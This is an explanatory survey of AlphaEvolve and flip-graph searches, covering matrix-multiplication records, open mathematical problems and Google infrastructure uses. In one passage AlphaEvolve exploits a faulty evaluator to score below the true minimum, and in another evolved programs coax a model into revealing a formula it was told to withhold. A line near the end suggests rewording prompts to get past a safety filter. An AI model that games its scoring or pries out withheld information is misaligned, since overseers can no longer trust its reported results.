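A flip doesn't reduce the number of multiplications by itself, but it changes which factors the terms share. After enough flips, two terms may share two of their three factors and can be merged, which is called a reduction. If they share both inputs, for example, they are the same multiplication sent to different outputs, and the scheme can do it once instead of twice. The flip graph links all schemes for a given size by flips and reductions, and the search is a random walk through it.

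A flip-graph search has a correct algorithm at every step, whereas a TensorGame player has nothing usable until the board reaches zero. Each step of the search takes so little computing that nearly all of them can be made at random. However, the search can spend a long time among schemes that have no reduction nearby. Yamato Arai, Yuma Ichikawa and Koji Hukushima addressed this in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) with a "plus" move, which splits one term into two. This makes the scheme longer, but often allows the search to reach a shorter one.

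Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) proved in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* that flips and plus moves alone connect every scheme modulo 2 to every other of the same size. The best scheme is therefore reachable from any starting scheme, but the graph is so large that a random walk may never find it.

### From 96 to 93 for 5×5 matrices

The starting point can matter as much as the search. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) describes an example from the 5×5 record modulo 2. AlphaTensor had found a scheme with 96 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer's hand-built search could get no lower than 97 when it started from the schoolbook method, but easily reached 95 when it started from AlphaTensor's scheme.

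The hand-built search soon worked without that help. Arai and colleagues began with 2×2 matrices, found a good scheme, enlarged it by one row or column, and searched again, until they reached a scheme for 5×5 matrices with 94 multiplications. This took much less computing than starting from the schoolbook method for 5×5 matrices. Moosbauer and Michael Poole then limited the search to schemes with a certain symmetry and reached 93, which AlphaEvolve later matched.

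Kauers and Wood extended the step-by-step approach to a "meta flip graph", in which a search can move between matrix sizes by adding or removing rows and columns. They also built starting points by joining two smaller schemes. For 3×4 by 4×6 matrices, one such starting point with 58 multiplications led to a scheme with 56, the old record, while another with 60 led to a scheme with 54.

AlphaEvolve had also reached 54 multiplications for this size. Kauers and Wood found schemes with one fewer multiplication than AlphaEvolve's for 3×4 by 4×8 (73) and 3×5 by 5×7 (79). For 3×4 by 4×7, their best scheme took 64, one more than AlphaEvolve's. They also ran searches starting from AlphaEvolve's schemes. These led to several improvements on the older records, but their other searches found all the same improvements.

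### Forty seconds on one graphics chip

By 2026, flip-graph searches had become much faster. Medley and colleagues wrote a version for graphics chips in which groups of 32 threads compare their terms directly in hardware to find possible flips. On one Nvidia H200, it takes about a billion steps per second for 7×7 matrices, compared with 1.7 million for Kauers and Moosbauer's program on a single processor core.

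This search found a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 in all ten runs, starting from the schoolbook method's 64 and taking about 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor needed a week of training on a large cluster, though it was working on many sizes at once. Medley and colleagues also had newer hardware, knew that 47 was possible, and had tuned their settings for each size. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the problem doesn't require a learned system. They still didn't find a scheme with 46, so AlphaTensor's record has stood for almost four years.

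Speed helps less with larger matrices. After five minutes on 5×5 matrices, the same program had reached an average of about 108 multiplications, well above the record of 93. For 7×7 matrices modulo 2, Medley and colleagues lowered the record from 248 to 245, but with a long automated run that kept restarting from the best schemes so far. They did not record the run's settings or duration, so how much computation the result required is unclear, as it is for AlphaEvolve.

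### Schemes that work only modulo 2

Most flip-graph searches work modulo 2 because adding and subtracting are the same there, which leaves fewer choices at each flip. A procedure called Hensel lifting can then sometimes turn the result into a scheme for ordinary numbers. It corrects the coefficients so that the scheme holds modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, until the coefficients can be identified as whole numbers or fractions.

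Lifting usually works, but not always. Kauers and Wood found a scheme for 4×5 by 5×6 that uses 89 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaEvolve's 90, but it appears to be valid only modulo 2. Their 73-multiplication scheme for 3×4 by 4×8 can be lifted, but the lifted coefficients include fractions whose denominators involve twelve primes. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, gives a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 as an example that cannot be lifted.

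The opposite problem, that some schemes have no counterpart modulo 2, matters more for the comparison with AlphaEvolve. A scheme that contains halves has none, because 2 equals 0 there and division by 0 is impossible. A search modulo 2 therefore can't find the 48-multiplication scheme in the forms now known. Kauers and Wood also searched modulo 3 and modulo 5, where halves exist, but only matched some existing records. AlphaEvolve's best-known matrix result thus belongs to a class of schemes that the strongest hand-built method has so far searched poorly.

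Some searches avoid lifting by allowing only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 in ordinary arithmetic. Perminov used this approach in *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix with 96 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's scheme for that size also took 96 but used complex numbers. Perminov's scheme works in any number system and needs no multiplication by constants.

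### Larger sizes and the current records

The best schemes for larger matrices mostly come from combining schemes for smaller ones. The ordinary way to combine two schemes is to use one inside the other, which gives a multiplication count equal to the product of their counts. Perminov's 2026 paper uses a better method that Smith introduced and Sedoglavic generalised.

One of his examples combines a 20-multiplication scheme for 2×3 by 3×4 with a 14-multiplication scheme for 2×4 by 4×2. The ordinary combination takes 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications. But eight of the 20 terms form four pairs, and the two terms in each pair have the same left-hand factor. For each pair, one can put the two right-hand blocks side by side and multiply them by that factor once, which takes 26 multiplications instead of 28. The total falls to 12 × 14 + 4 × 26 = 272.

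The method works best with schemes that have many shared factors, even if they aren't the shortest. Perminov used flip-graph searches to collect about 25 million schemes and then looked for good combinations. He improved the record for 207 of the 680 sizes up to 16×16 by 16×16. The runs took several days to two weeks on a laptop and a desktop computer. Only about a tenth of these improvements came directly from the flip-graph search. As with AlphaTensor's records for larger sizes, there were fewer independent discoveries than records.

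The table shows the lowest published counts for a selection of sizes, as of September 2026.

| Size | Arithmetic | Multiplications | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | Any | 23 | Laderman's scheme (1976) |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Ordinary, with halves | 48 | AlphaEvolve's solver, then a change of basis |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | Ordinary | 54 | AlphaEvolve's solver; also flip graphs |
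| 3×4 by 4×7 | Ordinary, with halves | 63 | AlphaEvolve's solver, then a change of basis |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | Ordinary, with fractions | 73 | Flip graphs (Kauers and Wood) |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 76 | AlphaTensor; AlphaEvolve matched it |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 93 | Flip graphs with symmetry; AlphaEvolve matched it |
| 7×7 by 7×7 | Modulo 2 | 245 | Flip graphs on a graphics chip (Medley and colleagues) |
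| 9×9 by 9×9 | Ordinary | 486 | Flip graphs and combined schemes (Perminov) |

For 3×3 matrices, no method has improved on Laderman's 23 multiplications in half a century, so some researchers now try to reduce the additions instead. *A 58-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reached 58 additions with a flip-graph search.

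## AlphaEvolve on open problems in mathematics

Besides matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent, though some of the improvements were tiny.

### From a fraction of a per cent to most of the gap

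AlphaEvolve raised the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The proven upper bound is 868, so the true answer could be much higher. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the larger study that followed in November 2025, describes the search. Each program proposed a fixed number of directions, and the evaluator placed a sphere in each one and added up how much the spheres overlapped. Rounding error usually keeps this total from reaching exactly zero, but a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove that an arrangement with no overlap exists.

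The gain on Erdős's minimum overlap problem was smaller still. The problem concerns ways to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of n. For each whole number k, one counts the ways to get k by subtracting a number in the second group from one in the first. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible. For large n, the smallest achievable value is a constant times n, and AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on that constant from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

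AlphaEvolve made a large gain on another problem, which concerns the sum of two numbers drawn independently from the same distribution. The goal is to make the distribution of the sum as close as possible to a flat block. On the measure used, a perfectly flat block scores 1, and the record was 0.88922. A quick AlphaEvolve experiment reached 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which adjust a function in whichever direction improves the score fastest. The AlphaEvolve team responded by running its experiment for longer. The system also arrived at gradient-based methods and eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

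A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, 0, 1, 4 and 6 are enough for n = 6. Mathematicians try to minimise the square of the set's size divided by n, which here is 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this record alone, but reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for a known construction called a Singer difference set.

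| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.4% |
| Minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.15% |
| Flatness of a sum | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 1 | 65% |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 | 8% |
| Few sums, many differences | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.3333 | 7% |

The proven limits may be unattainable, so AlphaEvolve may have closed more of the real gap than the last column suggests.

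The last row concerns sets of whole numbers that produce few distinct sums but many distinct differences. AlphaEvolve's record came from a set of 54,265 numbers. Two papers soon raised the bound to 1.173050 and then 1.173077, using methods closer to those behind the original record.

### Sixty-seven problems

For *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Tao and Wagner worked with two other mathematicians, Bogdan Georgiev and Javier Gómez-Serrano, to test AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The problems, both solved and unsolved, came from the literature, and most involve finding the best possible value of some quantity. Such problems suit AlphaEvolve, but the team reported every problem it tried, even those it attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

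One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64×64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. An earlier team that included Wagner had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but couldn't find them in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, with advice from the mathematicians that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetric and had most of its points near the edge.

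On other problems, AlphaEvolve fell well short of known results. In one, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which every evenly spaced selection (every second term, every third term and so on) has a running total that stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 without help, and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences. In a variant of the problem about sums and differences, it reached only 1.21 without hints, compared with a known bound of 1.2715.

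AlphaEvolve also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including those of Sendov, Crouzeix and Sidorenko. This is weak evidence about the system's ability, since the conjectures may be true.

Some of the matches may come more from the language model's memory than from the search. On the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result whose best case is a bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed that curve immediately or within two rounds. It did less well on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which the model didn't appear to recognise, reaching 1.508 when the known answer is about 1.5675. The second problem is also harder, because the obvious candidates don't give the best value, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

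Georgiev and his co-authors accept that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the individual improvements. They argue that AlphaEvolve's advantage is that it can work on many problems, usually with only a few hours' preparation and no close expert supervision for each. They think it is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They don't expect it to help where progress needs a deep new idea.

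AlphaEvolve worked on the problem of splitting the factorial of N, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, into N factors so that the smallest is as large as possible. For N = 140, an existing program made every factor at least 40, and AlphaEvolve raised the minimum to 41. It beat the program for 20 values of N. Other researchers later computed the exact answers with integer programming, a standard method for optimising whole-number choices. AlphaEvolve had reached the best possible answer for ten of the 20.

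### A score better than the best possible

The clearest example of AlphaEvolve exploiting its evaluator in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* comes from a problem about triangles in large graphs. The task is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a graph can have, given its share of all possible lines. With half the lines, the answer is zero, because you can split the points into two equal groups and draw lines only between the groups. With two-thirds of the lines, the answer is 2/9, which you get by doing the same with three equal groups.

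Alexander Razborov had already found the answer for every share of lines, so the team could use the problem as a test. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each one as a point, with its share of lines on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined neighbouring points with straight segments and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to make as small as possible.

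AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the true minimum because the evaluator joined the points for its graphs with straight lines. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between them passes through values that no graph can have. Halfway between one-half and two-thirds, for example, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.119. AlphaEvolve's graphs were all valid, but it had chosen them so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

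The team fixed the score by using only the bounds that each graph implies. Deleting edges from a graph never creates triangles, so the evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each graph's point. Adding edges creates triangles at a limited rate, so it drew a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The score became the area below all of these lines, which can't be smaller than the area under the true curve. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer.

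The team had asked AlphaEvolve for 100 lists of numbers without saying what they were for. The system didn't need to understand the problem to exploit the mistake, because it could do so just by selecting programs according to the faulty score.

In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask a cheap language model simple questions about it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but some wordings led it to include the formula in its answer, and the best programs used these to get the formula quickly. The team then restricted the answers to yes or no, which worked better, although the model often gave the wrong answer.

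### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n points contains either r points that all connect to one another or s points with no connections among them. R(3,3) is 6. Any six people include either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, but five people sitting in a ring, each knowing only the two people next to them, include neither kind of trio. In general, a graph with n points and neither pattern proves that the Ramsey number is at least n + 1.

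Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise nine of these lower bounds. Five rose by one:

- R(3,13), from 60 to 61
- R(3,18), from 99 to 100
- R(4,13), from 138 to 139
- R(4,14), from 147 to 148
- R(4,15), from 158 to 159

The other four bounds rose by more: R(4,16) from 170 to 174, R(4,18) from 205 to 209, R(4,19) from 213 to 219, and R(4,20) from 234 to 237. AlphaEvolve also matched the best known bound in 26 other cases, including all those with known exact values. The published table is blank for some well-known open cases, such as R(5,5), so these counts don't give a success rate.

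Each search started from a program that returned an empty graph, and each new program had to return two graphs. The first, if valid, scored one point per vertex. That score doubled if the graph matched the record size and quadrupled if it exceeded it. For R(3,13), where the record graph had 59 vertices, valid graphs with 58, 59 and 60 vertices would score 58, 118 and 240. The second graph could be larger and break the rules, and it added up to half a point for having few violations.

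The resulting programs all use some form of random search but start from different kinds of graph. For some easy cases, such as R(4,5), a random starting graph was enough. Seven of the nine record-breaking programs started from circulant graphs, in which the points form a ring and each point connects to those at certain fixed distances. The other two, for R(4,13) and R(4,15), started from graphs based on modular arithmetic.

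The program for R(3,13) first looks for a large circulant graph and then adds one point at a time. A new point could extend a set of 12 unconnected points to 13, so the program tries to connect each new point to at least one point in every such set of 12. It then makes random changes to remove any remaining triangles and sets of 13 unconnected points. Nagda and colleagues found that programs like this didn't seem to work on other Ramsey numbers, even when they ran for a long time.

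Earlier records came from searches designed by hand, each of which produced only a few results. Nagda and colleagues wrote one scoring procedure and let AlphaEvolve design the searches. AlphaEvolve still drew on existing knowledge of the field. Its R(4,13) program begins with the same kind of graph that Geoffrey Exoo and Milos Tatarevic had used for the previous record. For R(3,3) and R(3,4), the language model reproduced known graphs from memory.

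Within months, Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252*, beat one of the nine records, raising the lower bound for R(4,20) from 237 to 252 with a circulant graph of 251 points. Yu borrowed an idea from the record for R(4,22), whose graph uses distances that are fourth powers in modular arithmetic. With 251 points, fifth powers sort the 125 possible distances into five classes of 25. Yu combined two classes at a time and used random search to choose from the resulting 50 distances, 32 of which appear in the successful graph. An exact search on a desktop computer took about 1.5 seconds to confirm that no 20 points are all unconnected.

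AlphaEvolve's program for R(4,20) also started from circulant graphs, the family in which Yu found a much better answer. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound by 3, and Yu improved it by another 15 by searching a smaller part of that family. Yu used Grok 4.6, a general model, to help with the literature search, checking and writing, and reports having verified the mathematics independently.

### From an example to a theorem

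A single example graph can prove a lower bound on a Ramsey number, but an upper bound requires a proof that no larger graph works. AlphaEvolve usually supplies only the example, which can establish the exact value when someone else has already proved the matching upper bound.

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) found the exact values of three Zarankiewicz numbers. The team, based mainly at MIT and ETH Zürich, used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The numbers they studied give the most 1s that a grid of 0s and 1s can hold if no three rows and three columns have 1s at all nine of their crossings. OpenEvolve found grids with 116 ones for 11×21, 121 for 11×22 and 132 for 12×22. Other mathematicians had already proved that no grid of these sizes could have more under this restriction,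 so these values are exact.

Bhan and colleagues also give lower bounds for 41 other sizes, at a cost of about $15 to $30 per size. To their knowledge, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes. The system reached the best value for only four of seven sizes with known answers, so some of the 41 bounds are probably below the best possible values.

A finite example can also complete the proof of a general theorem. In 2025, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta applied AlphaEvolve to the hardness of approximation, a branch of complexity theory. Its theorems typically show that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can always get within a certain factor of the best answer. The proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into another one, often using a small structure called a gadget, and a better gadget can give a stronger theorem.

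AlphaEvolve found new gadgets and graphs for hardness proofs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists new hardness results for the metric travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, and for MAX-k-CUT, which is to divide a graph's points into k groups so that as many lines as possible run between groups. Nagda and colleagues say that people had to put significant effort into designing proofs that AlphaEvolve could contribute to. Those proofs use one small structure to establish a statement about inputs of every size.

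AlphaEvolve can also write a construction that seems to work for every size, but the evaluator can test it only on particular sizes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a misleading result of this kind, from a search for sets of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, that have few different sums and few different products. For primes near one billion, AlphaEvolve's sets had slightly fewer than N^1.5 of each, which looked like an improvement on the best known exponent. The mathematicians concluded that the effect came from the small size of the sets and would disappear for larger ones.

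AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid with p values for each coordinate, counted modulo a prime p, it found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. Deep Think, a Gemini system for extended reasoning, derived the formula and a proof. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, then rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

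The mathematical gain was modest because the previous best construction already had the same first two terms. The method also did not extend easily. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

On other problems, people contributed more of the mathematics. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction that was hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it and found a better one themselves, which improved on the best known construction. In a related problem about probability distributions, AlphaEvolve's examples resembled bell curves, which led to a general bound that Tao is proving in a separate paper.

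AlphaEvolve's results also exposed a mistake in the mathematicians' reasoning. They had a list of inequalities about polynomials that they believed was complete, and used AlphaEvolve to look for examples showing that nothing stronger was possible. The results suggested that stronger inequalities might hold, and the team then realised that it had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions, that the roots must sum to zero. The team proposed two new inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's examples, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved both.

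## AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres, chips and model training

Outsiders can't check AlphaEvolve's results inside Google the way they can check a new graph or matrix multiplication scheme, because the results depend on private code, workloads and hardware. Nearly all the figures come from Google or its customers. The best-documented case is a short formula that helps decide which machine runs which job.

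### Placing a job on a machine

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity (CPU) and some memory. If a machine runs out of one while it has some of the other left, it can't accept more jobs, and the leftover capacity is stranded. Novikov and colleagues treat job assignment as a version of the online bin-packing problem that FunSearch worked on, in which each item has two sizes, CPU and memory, and a machine must have room for both.

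Borg first works out which machines are available and have enough room. A scoring function then ranks them, and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, taking some other objectives into account. AlphaEvolve started from the function that Google was already using and arrived at this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 CPU cores and 4 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it.

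| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 cores, 8 GB | 5 cores, 40 GB |
| Shares used (c, m) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | −(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.125 + 8) ≈ −9 |
| Free after the job | 4 cores, 4 GB | 1 core, 36 GB |

The formula ranks machine A above machine B. On machine B, the job would leave 36 GB of memory but only one core free, and few later jobs could use that combination.

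The two ratios usually make up most of the score. They add up to 2 when the job uses equal shares of both resources, which leaves the machine's balance of free CPU and memory unchanged, and their sum grows without limit as the shares move apart. The first two terms never add up to more than 2, and they give machines with more room a higher score. For example, a job that would use 10 per cent of both resources scores −2.2, compared with −3 for one that would use half. This preference for machines with more room is the opposite of best fit, the rule from which FunSearch started.

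During the search, a simulator scored the candidates using historical snapshots of jobs and capacity across Google's data centres. The team then tested the winning formula on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing function, so Google deployed it across its fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

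A bad formula could have wasted capacity, but it couldn't have put a job on a machine without room for it, because Borg had already excluded those machines. The bigger risk was that AlphaEvolve had exploited some error in the simulator. The measurements from real data centres are therefore the most important evidence, although nobody outside Google has checked them. The white paper doesn't give the old formula or compare the new one with standard packing rules, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from replacing a weak formula.

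Google hasn't said how much money this saves. The technology outlet VentureBeat estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year, based on capital spending of tens of billions. For example, 0.7 per cent of $50 billion is $350 million. The estimate is rough because capital spending also pays for land and buildings, and recovered capacity saves money only if Google would otherwise have bought more.

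### Why Google chose code over a trained network

Novikov and colleagues considered deep reinforcement learning for the scheduling problem but preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They don't give figures for the difference in performance. The formula is easier to interpret because an engineer can work out by hand why it sent a job to machine A, which they couldn't do with a neural network.

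The alternative was probably a network that would choose machines itself while the data centre was running. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev used their networks only to search for schemes and programs that people could read. Google's reasons are therefore arguments against putting a trained network in charge of a critical system, but they are little help in judging whether reinforcement learning or a language model is better at finding the formula.

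### Matrix kernels and Gemini's training time

A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a specialised chip. A kernel for multiplying large matrices splits them into tiles, and the tile size determines how well the chip balances calculation against moving data. The best size depends on the chip, the compiler, the shape of the matrices and the operations before and after the multiplication. Engineers usually either search again for each new shape or write a rule by hand, which can take months.

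AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing tile sizes in an important kernel used to train Gemini. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to optimise for and kept the rest for testing. They didn't need to check the kernel's output for each new rule, because changing the tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation.

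With AlphaEvolve's rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. The kernel had therefore probably taken up about 4 to 5 per cent of the training time. The automated experiments took days, whereas engineers would have needed several months. Google put the rule into production to train Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve is built on.

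This gain has nothing to do with AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication records, since the new rule only changes how the chip divides up the work.

### A circuit and an attention kernel

AlphaEvolve also edited the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix multiplication unit to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it does. It removed some unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

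Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently. So the finished chip would probably have had it anyway, and AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier and in a form that engineers could read. Google's marketing made a broader claim. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) wrote that AlphaEvolve had "accelerated the design" of Google's next TPUs by discovering more efficient circuits, but the white paper they cite describes only this one simplification.

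The last of the white paper's four cases concerns attention, the central calculation in a transformer. AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, a widely used version of it, for one model running on graphics chips. It edited the compiler's intermediate code, which people rarely edit directly and which the compiler had already optimised heavily.

AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32 per cent faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15 per cent faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's outputs with the original code's on random inputs. Because random tests can miss rare errors, human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues present this as a demonstration that could lead to better compilers, and they don't report using the code in production.

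### Faster calculations on encrypted data

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives far more detail about a later project. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. A hospital could, for example, send encrypted records to a cloud service and get back an encrypted result that only the hospital can decrypt. But these calculations take between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much computing and memory as ordinary ones.

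The researchers, mainly from Google, started with well-optimised code for two encryption schemes, TFHE and CKKS. They ran AlphaEvolve for 24 hours on 100 TPU v5e chips. The largest gain was in bootstrapping, a step that refreshes TFHE's encrypted data so that calculations can continue. It went from 10 milliseconds to 4, thanks mostly to three changes:

- Handling eight passes of a loop together let the chip reuse data that it had been loading again each time. This reduced the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8.
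- Splitting a large block of data in two let the chip load one part while it worked on another, which reduced the time to 6.3 milliseconds.
- Removing an unnecessary conversion reduced it to about 3.5 milliseconds. The old code turned numbers between 0 and 255 into 8-bit integers, although their existing format could already represent them accurately.

(The paper isn't consistent about whether these times cover all of bootstrapping or only its main routine, which is why the last one is below 4.)

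For CKKS, AlphaEvolve made multiplication 1.18 times as fast. It made rotation, which moves the values in an encrypted list to new positions, 1.31 times as fast. Both gains came mainly from better tile sizes. The researchers had written their prompts to encourage implementation changes like these and discourage new algorithms.

A faster encryption program must still give correct answers and keep information secure. The TFHE tests encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program, decrypted the results and checked them against the right answers. For CKKS, the evaluator used a hidden set of test cases. The system also rejected changes to the encryption settings that would have weakened the security below a standard level. A programmer still reviews the best program before it goes into the library. The researchers would like software to prove that the old and new programs are equivalent, but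 describe this as an unsolved research problem.

### What Google and its customers reported in 2026

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. They report that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast store for data that a computer will probably need again soon. Similar work had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9 per cent.

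Spanner, Google's large distributed database, writes new data to separate files and later merges them, so it writes the same data several times. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging, and Spanner now writes 20 per cent less data for every byte a user submits.

The update also covers some scientific uses. AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. On a standard problem in running electricity grids, it raised the rate at which a neural network found workable solutions from 14 to over 88 per cent. Pushmeet Kohli, Google Cloud's chief scientist, says the power-grid work was done in simulations.

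When Google opened the service to all its cloud customers in July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius published a list of customers' results. All of these figures are self-reported:

| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | Training a large model | Twice the training speed, after nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks |
| FM Logistic | Routes through a warehouse | 10.4 per cent better, saving over 15,000 km of staff travel |
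| Coolblue (online shop) | Forecasting demand over 28 days | Forecast error reduced by over 5 per cent in 200 iterations |
| Kinaxis (supply-chain software) | Forecasting | Over 22 per cent better on key accuracy measures and over 90 per cent less running time, in early tests |
| JetBrains (programming tools) | Speeding up its code editor | 15 to 20 per cent faster |

Percentages like these depend heavily on the starting point. A company called Pebble reports 56 per cent less error in a model that predicts how fast graphics chips will run AI systems, but the original model applied the same correction factor of 0.8 to every workload. The list is also part of a product launch, so it probably leaves out customers who tried AlphaEvolve without success. It can show that the system is useful in many industries, but not how often it succeeds.

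A group at Old Dominion University says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a formula for death rates in old age, published in the 1990s, "with no prior knowledge of that literature". This claim needs particular caution because Gemini could easily have encountered the formula in training, even if the researchers left it out of the prompt. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was more restrained. It called its tests on the Frontier supercomputer an encouraging first step and gave no figure for a speed-up.

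### What a customer supplies and receives

Like any AlphaEvolve user, a customer supplies a marked starting program, a problem description and an evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that Google provides the language models, the database of programs and the software that builds the prompts. The customer's computer requests a candidate program, runs it and sends back its scores, along with any comments that might help the model. The customer can retrieve the best programs as ordinary code at the end.

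The evaluator can run anywhere, so customers can keep their test data and special hardware to themselves, but Google's servers store the full source code of every candidate program. Customers also have to run code that no person has read. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises them to reject programs that contain certain risky commands and to limit each test to 30 minutes or less.

AlphaEvolve maximises scores, so a customer who wants a faster program submits the running time as a negative number, such as −42.5 for 42.5 milliseconds. Google Cloud also recommends an evaluator that gives a program the same score every time, which is difficult when the score is a running time.

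Choosing what to measure still takes knowledge of the business. Coolblue's evaluator, for example, combined forecasts for the next seven days with forecasts for the full 28 and penalised underestimates heavily because they could leave the shop out of stock.

An experiment can run for up to seven days and test up to 100,000 programs, though the default is 100. Customers can choose up to two Gemini models or accept the default, which changes as new models come out. The default was Gemini 2.5 Flash until the end of June 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon is set as the default for experiments created from 26 October. Two otherwise identical experiments may therefore use different models unless the customer specifies one.

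The service blocks some uses, including attempts to break encryption, according to Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions*. Its safety filter can also discard candidates without an error message, leaving the customer's program waiting indefinitely. Rewording the problem description or shortening the error messages sent back to the model can help.

Google Cloud advises customers not to start with a program that is already close to the best possible, because AlphaEvolve will struggle to improve it. The advice is sensible, but starting with a weaker program also makes large percentage gains easier to achieve. Google Cloud also says that AlphaEvolve isn't suitable for problems such as linear programming, where the goal and every constraint are weighted sums. Standard solvers already give exact answers to these problems and would probably do better.

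## How much of the result comes from the model and how much from the search

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time on matrix multiplication and kissing number problems. They removed evolution, the extra context in the prompts, the evolution of the prompts themselves, whole-file editing, and the larger language model. Each removal made the results worse wherever they tested it.

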